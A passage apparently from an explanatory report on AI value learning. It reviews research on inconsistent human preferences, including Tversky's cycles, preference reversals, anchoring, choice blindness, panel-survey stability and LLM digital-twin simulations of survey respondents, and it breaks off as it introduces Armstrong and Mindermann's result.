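Grace also imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. By trading back and forth, he can get from $1 to $2, and eventually to almost any combination of apples and money, without making a trade he minds. His preferences therefore imply that all these combinations are equally good. From that position, he could judge it better to become either more or less coherent.

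Grace notes that slightly incoherent people do not think everything is equally good, and she has the impression that people become more coherent over time. This may be because they are surer of some preferences than of others. The woman has to weigh price against noise or location when she compares two flats, but she has nothing to weigh when she compares having the cheap flat with having the same flat and $3 less. If she gives up the preferences she is least sure of, she will change her mind about a flat and still prefer more money to less.

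She could remove the cycle by reversing any one of three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Quiet over cheap | Cheap, central, quiet |
| Cheap over central | Central, quiet, cheap |
| Central over quiet | Quiet, cheap, central |

Each solution keeps two of her three original preferences, and each makes a different flat the best. The axioms do not favour any of these solutions, and they also leave open how much she likes the middle flat. If the best has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the middle one could have any utility in between, and which gambles she would accept depends on that utility.

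The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that rational preferences need not be complete, as long as they can be completed without violating the other requirements of rationality. The preferences of the woman with the egg and the album meet this condition, so a learner could fill in the gap without overruling anything she has said. But it could not give the woman choosing a flat a utility function without overruling at least one of her preferences.

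The learner might look for the weakest preference. If she would pay $100 a month to live in the central flat rather than the quiet one, but only $5 a month for the quiet flat rather than the cheap one, reversing the $5 preference would seem to change the least. But a desire's strength does not determine whether it has authority, as Watson's squash player shows. The learner could instead point out the cycle and let her decide which preference to give up. She might decide only because the learner asked, and she might have decided differently if it had first asked about a different pair of flats.

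## Laboratory experiments on consistency of choice

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people's choices are consistent and how much they depend on the way the question is asked. They give students, gamblers or ordinary households a long series of decisions, often for real money, and compare the answers. People often contradict themselves, but researchers disagree about what the contradictions mean.

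### Cycles among gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles of preference using five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5. Each later gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with e, which offered an 11/24 chance of $4. Each gamble's card stated the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the better odds.

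He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices.

Another student later described his method almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When asked whether this method might lead to cycles, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

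Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences were never cyclical. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Two thirds of the time she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre. She always picks the place nearer to her last class, so her ranking on any one day is transitive, but it changes because she teaches in a different building each day.

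If a person always has some transitive ranking, even one that keeps changing, her choices among any three options must satisfy:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose she ranks A above B on 90 per cent of days and B above C on 90 per cent. Both must be true on at least 80 per cent of days, and on those days she also ranks A above C. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, exactly 1, so they pass. If the woman looking for a flat gives each of her cyclical answers 73 per cent of the time, she scores 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27, or 1.19, so no mixture of rankings could produce her answers.

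Tversky's student also fails the test. He chose a over d 45 per cent of the time, so the sum for gambles a, d and e is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance can produce an excess this large, and Regenwetter and colleagues found that his choices as a whole did not differ significantly from what changing but transitive rankings could produce. Only one of Tversky's eight students made choices that differed significantly from this model.

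Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the inequalities to a statistically significant degree, and both came from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three such violations at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The test was also fairly sensitive. When the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 patterns that broke the inequalities, it detected about 77 per cent of them.

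Defending transitivity this way means accepting that preferences are somewhat less stable. A Bradley-Terry model would give the adviser's three meeting places equal scores, as it does with the three flats, unless its designer included the day of the week in the description of the state. Nobody knows what to include for a student whose ranking of gambles changes within an hour.

The dispute has continued. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, focuses on the assumption that people draw a ranking at random each time they choose. If a ranking lasts for several choices, the order of the answers contains evidence that percentages leave out. *Risky decision making* lists three failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found predictable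 cycles in many individuals' majority choices. Regenwetter and colleagues could accept this finding and still deny that those people had cyclical preferences at any one moment.

Other gambles may be better at producing real cycles. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | $2, $4 or $9 |
| Y | $1, $6 or $8 |
| Z | $3, $5 or $7 |

Suppose three lotteries, X, Y and Z, are each worth $5 on average. When they are played independently, X pays more than Y five times in nine, Y pays more than Z five times in nine, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox. They report that such cycles can be the most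 common pattern of preference, even after considering explanations in which people choose randomly among transitive rankings.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Cycles appear when people answer the same kind of question about different pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, instead asked two kinds of question about the same pair. One pair looked like this:

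| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. If choices and prices both reflect how much a person values a bet, the bet she chooses should also get the higher price. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 144 students never made one.

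Carelessness cannot easily explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference but sometimes misreported it, with error rates that could differ between pricing and choosing. No combination of error rates fitted the data. They suggested that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and do not reduce it enough for the risk of losing. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

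The students in that experiment only imagined the bets. In a later one, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel after long instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final decision. Six still made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five others sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times in a row, but whose final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The student would lose 150 points without playing either bet.

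The researchers tried to talk 11 of the 14 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more only after hearing how the money pump would work. The remaining two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt. One student said the long shot seemed worth a different amount when he was not comparing it with another bet.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments that they had designed to discredit these findings. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that students might behave oddly for psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, checked whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised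 the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals.

A reversal could arise because a person's preferences form a cycle, or because her prices do not match her choices. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. She then chooses between each bet and $5. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot. If she prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, her choices alone form a cycle. Only 10 per cent of the reversals in their study came from cycles. In nearly two thirds, the person had overpriced the long shot.

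Slovic points out that calling this "overpricing" means only that her choice and her price disagree, not that the choice reveals what she really wants and the price is a mistake.

People's choices and prices also conflict when no gambling is involved. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent chose the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75 per cent named a higher sum for the later one. An observer would think them impatient after the first question and patient after the second. In another experiment, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

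### Arbitrary prices and swapped photographs

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to go through with a purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

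The students nevertheless agreed about which products were worth more. Over 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the finer of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". Someone who starts with an arbitrary price for one item then prices similar items sensibly in relation to it, so her answers can appear to come from a stable utility function. A learner that checked only whether a student's prices were consistent with each other would not detect that the starting price was arbitrary.

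Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little anchoring with ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) still found a moderate effect on average. Anchors probably influence the prices people name, but usually by less than the threefold difference found for the keyboard.

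Choice blindness raises doubts about people's explanations of their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

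Someone who misses a swap may still have had a preference. She might have liked one face slightly more, forgotten which it was, and trusted the experimenter. In a follow-up published in 2014, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose again between the same faces. When people had missed a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. They seem to have treated the false record of their choice as evidence about what they liked. A machine that misreported a user's past choices to her might change her later ones in the same way.

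### Measuring how consistent someone is

Experiments designed to produce contradictions are a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves. Economists have a more general test, based on what people buy at different prices. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another for less, they infer that she prefers the first. Suppose she has $10 to spend on drinks each week:

| | Coffee | Tea | What she buys for $10 | Cost of the other week's basket |
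|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |

Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left for more drinks. She therefore seems to prefer week 1's basket in week 1 and week 2's basket in week 2. No utility function under which more drinks are better can fit both purchases. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, whether between two baskets or among three or more, some such utility function fits all of them.

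Afriat's index measures how serious a contradiction is. The researcher shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. If the shopper had $8 to spend each week instead of $10, the other basket would use up her whole budget, and her choices would no longer show that she had passed up a strictly better deal. Her index is therefore 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

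Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured this index for 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person decided 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, at varying exchange rates, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The average index was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Random choices would usually score much lower. Households with higher scores tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers accounted for income and education, which suggests the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

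A high score does not mean that someone chose well. A participant who always put everything into the left-hand account would score 1, even though the other account would often have given her the same chance of a larger payment. A low score could also come from a change in taste, such as if the shopper had stopped liking tea between the two weeks. But Choi and colleagues collected all 25 decisions in a short period, so changing tastes probably do not explain most of the participants' contradictions.

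### Plans, impatience and the future self

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) tested whether people stick to their plans. They paid about a hundred students to do tedious jobs, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, over several weeks. The students first decided how to divide the work between two future dates. When the first date arrived, they divided it again and assigned about 9 per cent less work to that day than they had planned.

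Economists describe this pattern by multiplying the value of everything after today by a number β, different from the β in Boltzmann rationality. A β of 1 means the present gets no special weight, and a β below 1 means people put off costs and bring forward pleasures when the moment comes. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at about 0.89 for work but 0.97 for money. Someone who receives money today need not spend it today, so choosing an earlier payment may have little to do with wanting to enjoy something sooner. Choices between payments, like K.C.'s, could therefore lead a learner to underestimate how often a person will abandon her plans to work.

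Most of the students agreed to bind themselves to their earlier decision when this was free, but very few would pay more than a trivial amount to do so. These results don't clearly show whether they regarded their later choice as a mistake. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates of β from experiments with a similar design. They found that the kind of reward was the main source of differences between studies, but its effect weakened when they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish stronger results.

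People may also be impatient because they do not fully identify with the future self who will benefit from waiting. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) tested this idea of Parfit's on students about to graduate. Some read that a person's identity changes greatly around graduation, and others that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. A few minutes of reading may have changed their beliefs about their future selves, but presumably not their tastes in rewards.

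The text might also have made participants less certain what they would want in a year, which would give even someone who cared fully about her future self a reason to take the reward now. Related evidence is mixed. Shane Frederick (2003) found no relation between how similar people expected to be to their future selves and how steeply they discounted future rewards, but Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues (2009) found that people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient and had saved more. If reading an essay by Parfit can change how patient a person is, a learner could not treat her patience as a fixed part of her reward function.

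### Error, discovery or construction

An economist who believes in stable preferences can attribute these inconsistencies to error. This explanation works reasonably well for Tversky's gambles if the errors include moment-to-moment changes in ranking, but simple errors do not explain why nearly all preference reversals go in the same direction. A more complicated theory of error might, such as that of Collins and James (2015), which combines random choice with differences in how people respond to each kind of question.

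In 1996 Plott drew a different conclusion from the experiments that had surprised him, proposing that people have underlying preferences but must discover them through practice and feedback. On his account, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first and become consistent as they learn what they want. This would explain why reversals fade in some markets. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared market and non-market versions of the task and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Slovic, the reversals finally disappeared in market settings with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

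People can become consistent without discovering anything about themselves. When they are penalised for contradictions, they can learn to avoid them by changing either the prices they state or their choices. Collins and James warn that fewer reversals need not mean more rational behaviour. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the price in the previous round. If people were discovering what an item was worth to them, the previous price should not have affected their bids in this way. It is just as hard to tell why students gave in to Lichtenstein and Slovic, since the interviewer argued more forcefully the longer they held out.

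Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires: one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thought the evidence fitted the third umpire best when options are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He did not claim that people construct a new preference every time they make a simple, familiar choice, such as between coffee and tea.

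Reversals between choices and prices support Slovic's view, because the options stay the same and only the form of the question changes. Anchoring also supports it, though less strongly since the failed replications. But almost all of Ariely's students valued the keyboard above the trackball, so they were not making everything up. A person may know which of two things she prefers without a fixed idea of how much more she would pay for it. If so, a learner that needs only a ranking can rely on her answers more than a learner that needs a utility for each outcome.

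If people construct some of their preferences, whoever asks the questions helps to construct them. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers who put a price on nature should work "not as archaeologists", uncovering values that already exist, "but as architects" who help people form values they can defend. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea of constructed preference to people who rate AI systems' answers.

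None of these experiments can show how consistent people are when they care a great deal about the outcome. In Tversky's main experiment, the average values of the best and worst gambles differed by 37 cents, and Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched their bets in value. Both designs make it easy for small influences to change people's choices. In a new group of 36 students, the number who fitted Tversky's cyclical pattern fell from 13 to 6 when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles.

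Larger stakes might not remove the contradictions. Someone choosing a career or a cancer treatment has more reason to think carefully, but less practice and no chance to make the same decision 20 times. Most of these tasks last an hour or two, so they cannot show whether a person has held a preference for years or formed it that afternoon and will have forgotten it by the following week.

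## Surveys that question the same people again

In panel surveys, researchers ask the same people the same questions weeks or years apart to measure how long a preference lasts. They have used these surveys to study political attitudes, willingness to take risks, patience and basic values. More recently, they have compared how well people repeat their own answers with how well a machine predicts those answers.

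### What a repeated question measures

Test-retest reliability is usually the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. It is 1 if the second answers line up perfectly with the first, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, researchers usually wait one or two weeks and treat a correlation of 0.8 as evidence that a measure is reliable.

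The correlation compares people with one another. If everyone in a town became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, even though they would all now want something different. The correlation can also be low because people barely differ, so that small errors in their answers are enough to change their order.

When a figure is low, people may have changed their minds. They may also have a steady opinion but misread the question, or have no opinion and answer anyway. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, with half on each side, and that 200 of them give a different answer a year later. The correlation is 0.6, whichever of these explanations is true:

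| Why 200 people switched | Switchers who keep their new answer in a third interview | People whose first and third answers match |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of people change their minds each year | 160 of 200 | 680 of 1,000 |
| Everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it 11 per cent of the time | 100 of 200 | 800 of 1,000 |
| 600 people have a fixed opinion and 400 answer at random | 100 of 200 | 800 of 1,000 |

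A third interview therefore distinguishes lasting change from errors and guesses. If people are changing their minds, most switchers keep their new answer, and answers from the first interview predict later ones less well as time passes. If the switches are errors or guesses, half of the switchers go back, and answers from the first interview predict those in the third as well as answers from the second do.

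Three interviews are not enough to distinguish errors from guesses, but a fourth would help. If 400 people were guessing, about 150 would say yes twice and no twice over the four interviews. If everyone had a fixed opinion and sometimes misreported it, only about 60 would do so.

### Voters with and without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as those from 1958. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on this question and that everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. He called such answers "non-attitudes".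 Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results can change dramatically when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

Christopher Achen (1975) reanalysed the same interviews on the assumption that each voter had a real position but reported it with some error. After he allowed for the error, the underlying positions were very stable. The size of the error had little to do with how educated or politically interested a voter was, even though people who know little about politics should guess more often. He therefore attributed the error to vague questions rather than to voters' lack of real opinions.

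Both accounts fit the pattern in which half of the switchers go back, but they have different consequences for a value learner. If Achen is right, averaging a woman's answers brings the learner closer to what she thinks. If Converse is right and she is guessing, her average settles near the middle of the scale, and the learner will mistake her for a convinced moderate. An intermediate possibility, close to Slovic's idea of constructed preferences, is that she has several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answers from whichever comes to mind. Her average then reflects the balance of those thoughts, even though she had no answer ready.

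Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied the three-interview test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Interviewers had questioned each person three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey estimated two numbers, here called c and u:

expected third answer = constant + c × [u × second answer + (1 − u) × first answer]

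The number c measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and u measures how much of that prediction comes from the second answer. If people always return to a settled level after a change, the first two answers are equally informative and u is 0.5. If changes last, u moves towards 1.

For 75 of the questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence that u was above 0.5, and for most of the questions it lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those kept their new answer. If every switch had been an error or a passing mood, about half of the switchers, or 129, would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, 18 people, as evidence of lasting change. The true number may be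 nearer 37, which is still less than 2 per cent of the sample, because 37 people who changed for good plus half of the other 220 switchers makes 147.

Views on gay rights, which political leaders were debating and revising at the time, were one exception, with lasting change on all six questions. People who switched parties were more likely to keep their new position than people who moved between "liberal" and "conservative", perhaps because joining a party is a public act. On some questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change came entirely from people aged 30 or under.

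Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest u, but only in the panel during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. A voter who trusts only presidents from her own party would have changed her answer then without changing what she wanted. A learner that recorded only her rating of "the executive branch" would wrongly infer that her preferences had changed.

Kiley and Vaisey's method can also miss real change. Errors pull u towards 0.5, which can hide some of it, and someone who sincerely changed her mind before every interview would look as if she were guessing. If the whole population shifts in one direction, u stays the same. Four years is also a short part of a life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that the finding that change is rare conflicts with growing evidence that attitudes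 and values shift after major life transitions.

The discussion of Parfit described a learner that can discount old choices by a factor w. These survey results provide measurements that help set w, which thought experiments could not. On most of these questions, an answer from four years ago deserves about as much weight as one from two years ago. A learner that kept only the latest answer would discard good evidence and change its estimate with every short-term fluctuation.

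### Appetite for risk and patience

Researchers measure willingness to take risks by asking people how willing they are, by asking how often they drink, smoke or gamble, or by giving them a task such as choosing between lotteries. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) used 39 such measures and extracted a general risk factor from what the measures had in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor had a reliability of 0.85 when 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later. Many of the individual tasks were less reliable.

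In a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 panels with a total of 579,114 respondents and fitted a model that separates random error from gradual change. Reliability was 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks and 0.60 for their reports of how often they did risky things. It was only 0.25 for tasks, lower than for measures of mood.

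Tasks may do badly because the rules of a laboratory game leave little room for personality, or because some people misunderstand the odds. Someone who describes herself as cautious is also summarising years of memories, whereas a task samples a few minutes of behaviour. The tasks' poor performance is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on observed choices. Some choices are reliable, however, and smoking had the highest reliability of any behaviour in the analysis, at 0.91. But smoking is addictive, and smokers who resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict would help to raise that figure. A learner that took stability as a sign of what people really want would therefore serve cravings that these smokers wish they did not have.

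The average correlation between two measures of risk preference was also low, at 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or less. Error in the individual measures explained almost none of the inconsistency between them. Even if a woman makes the same lottery choices every year, those choices are a poor guide to how she drives or whether she would leave a secure job, so a utility function with a single setting for caution would misdescribe her.

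Patience seems to be fairly stable over a year. Kris Kirby (2009) gave 100 undergraduates a set of choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, then repeated the test with those who returned. Their new discount rates had a correlation with their original ones of 0.77 for the 81 who returned after five weeks and 0.63 for the 46 who returned after 57 weeks. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) offered real payments to about 1,400 people over two years and also found that individuals' patience was fairly stable. Some people's choices changed, but these changes were not correlated with changes in income or family circumstances in their tax records. Both studies used money, so they don't show whether people are equally consistent about putting off work.

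### Basic values and the end-of-history illusion

Values might last longer than opinions about particular policies. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and universalism, his term for concern for the welfare of all people. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read short descriptions of people who each care about a certain thing and rate how similar each person is to them.

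Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed young Italian adults for eight years. Those who cared more than their peers about a given value at the start mostly still did at the end, although the average importance of some values had shifted. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that changes in different values are related. For example, when people come to care more about achievement, they also tend to care more about power and less about universalism. A value-learning system could therefore use one change to make a reasonable guess about others.

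Moving to a new country can change people's values, sometimes only temporarily. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who emigrated from Russia to Finland. Universalism and security became more important to them after the move, but by a later follow-up their values had moved back towards where they started. This resembles the return to a settled level that Kiley and Vaisey describe, except that the change lasted for months or years. A learner that observed these migrants just after they arrived would have mistaken a temporary change for a lasting one.

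A learner could also ask people how much they expect to change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a band today that had been their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end-of-history illusion", because people seemed to believe that they had just become the person they would remain.

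The study compared some people's memories with other people's forecasts and didn't follow anyone for ten years. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, particularly if they like to think they have improved. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from an American panel whose members had their personalities measured about a decade apart, and found about as much change as people remembered. They had no such check for values and tastes.

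Predicted and reported change can also differ for a statistical reason. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 6 and expects the rating to move by a point in the next decade, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single forecast is 4, which implies no change. Ten years later she reports a change of one point, although she was never under an illusion. This objection does not explain the concert prices, because a band she may stop liking is worth less to her whatever she comes to like instead. But those prices were hypothetical, and the anchoring experiments give some reason not to rely too heavily on the exact amounts.

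### Predicting a particular person

Repeated answers also provide a standard for judging machines that imitate people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Twin-2K-500* that in the original version of the study, the simulations matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

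In the revised version, which uses a newer model, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their General Social Survey answers. Simulations based on both an interview and other survey answers got 72.8 per cent right, or 92 per cent of the participants' rate. But predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent of that rate. The simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between this baseline and the participants' own consistency. In economic games played for money, the simulations predicted choices no better than the average choice did.

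Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for the same purpose. Their 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them. Their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7 per cent. "Digital twins", language models each given one person's other answers, scored 71.7 per cent, and random guessing scored 59.2 per cent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The twins scored 74.8 per cent, while a model given no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was only 0.20.

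Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while capturing so little about the person it imitates. They split each answer into the question's average answer and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the average for everyone beat the language models in all four datasets they examined, including Toubia and colleagues'.

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions to estimate that 61 per cent of the variation in people's deviations remained about four weeks later. They call the rest noise, although two interviews cannot show how much of it came from people changing their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) makes the same point about human retests, and treats the human figure as a lower bound on reliability.

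About nine tenths of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Very little was a general tendency, such as giving higher ratings than other people. The language model recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. More detailed profiles and newer models helped only slightly, and fine-tuning on human answers made predictions of this part worse.

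These results look less encouraging than Park and colleagues', but the two may be compatible. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten more. Ahn and colleagues' model also did far better on questions about government policy than on other questions, probably because the profiles recorded people's politics. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, 2026) likewise found that, in a Dutch panel, simulations did best on questions where people's answers vary little and worst on subjective questions and unusual answers. A model can infer a preference that is close to something the person has told it, but it can't infer most of her other preferences from a general description of her.

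A machine could predict a person's survey answers better than she could by looking up what she said last month, because her earlier answers contain error too. On Ahn and colleagues' figures, a person's previous answer accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in her later deviations, while a machine with an exact measure of her stable position would account for 61 per cent.

Consistency also doesn't show that a language model represents a person accurately, because a model could give the same wrong answer every time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when 31 models were asked to play the same survey respondents repeatedly, 23 matched or exceeded a published consistency figure for real people.

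### How many answers, and for how long

A preference with low reliability may still be learnable if the learner can observe it often enough. If errors are independent and the preference does not change in the meantime, the average of k observations, each with reliability r, has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a learner would need about three of the self-descriptions in Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, or about twelve sessions with a typical risk task. More observations will not help if the person has no opinion, and they will mislead the learner if her preference changes while it collects them.

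The learner also has to act before the preference changes. General political attitudes are good candidates for learning, since most people over 30 return to much the same position for at least four years. There is evidence that values stay stable for up to about eight years, patience about money for about a year, and answers to miscellaneous survey questions for about a month. A learner should still check someone's values again after they emigrate. These intervals reflect how long researchers kept asking, so some of the preferences may last much longer.

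These findings all concern how people compare with one another. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-described willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age and less stable in youth, when people make many of the choices that long-term plans depend on. An AI system helping a 22-year-old woman choose a career would be learning from her at one of the least settled times of her life, and her own prediction of what she will want at 40 may not help much.

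## Proofs about inferring desires from inconsistent behaviour

Experiments and surveys can show that someone has contradicted herself, but not which of her answers was the mistake. A value learner meant to serve people better than they serve themselves has to judge whether each choice it observes was a mistake. Computer scientists have proved that in general it could not work this out from the choices alone, even with unlimited data, and that what it can learn depends on what its designer assumes about human error.

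### Any desire fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p, their name for the behavioural model, turns that reward function into behaviour. All her skill, ignorance and bias belong to the planner. If π stands for her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then:

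p(R) = π

They suppose the learner already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more from watching her for longer. But it still has to work out how much of her behaviour comes from R and how much from p.

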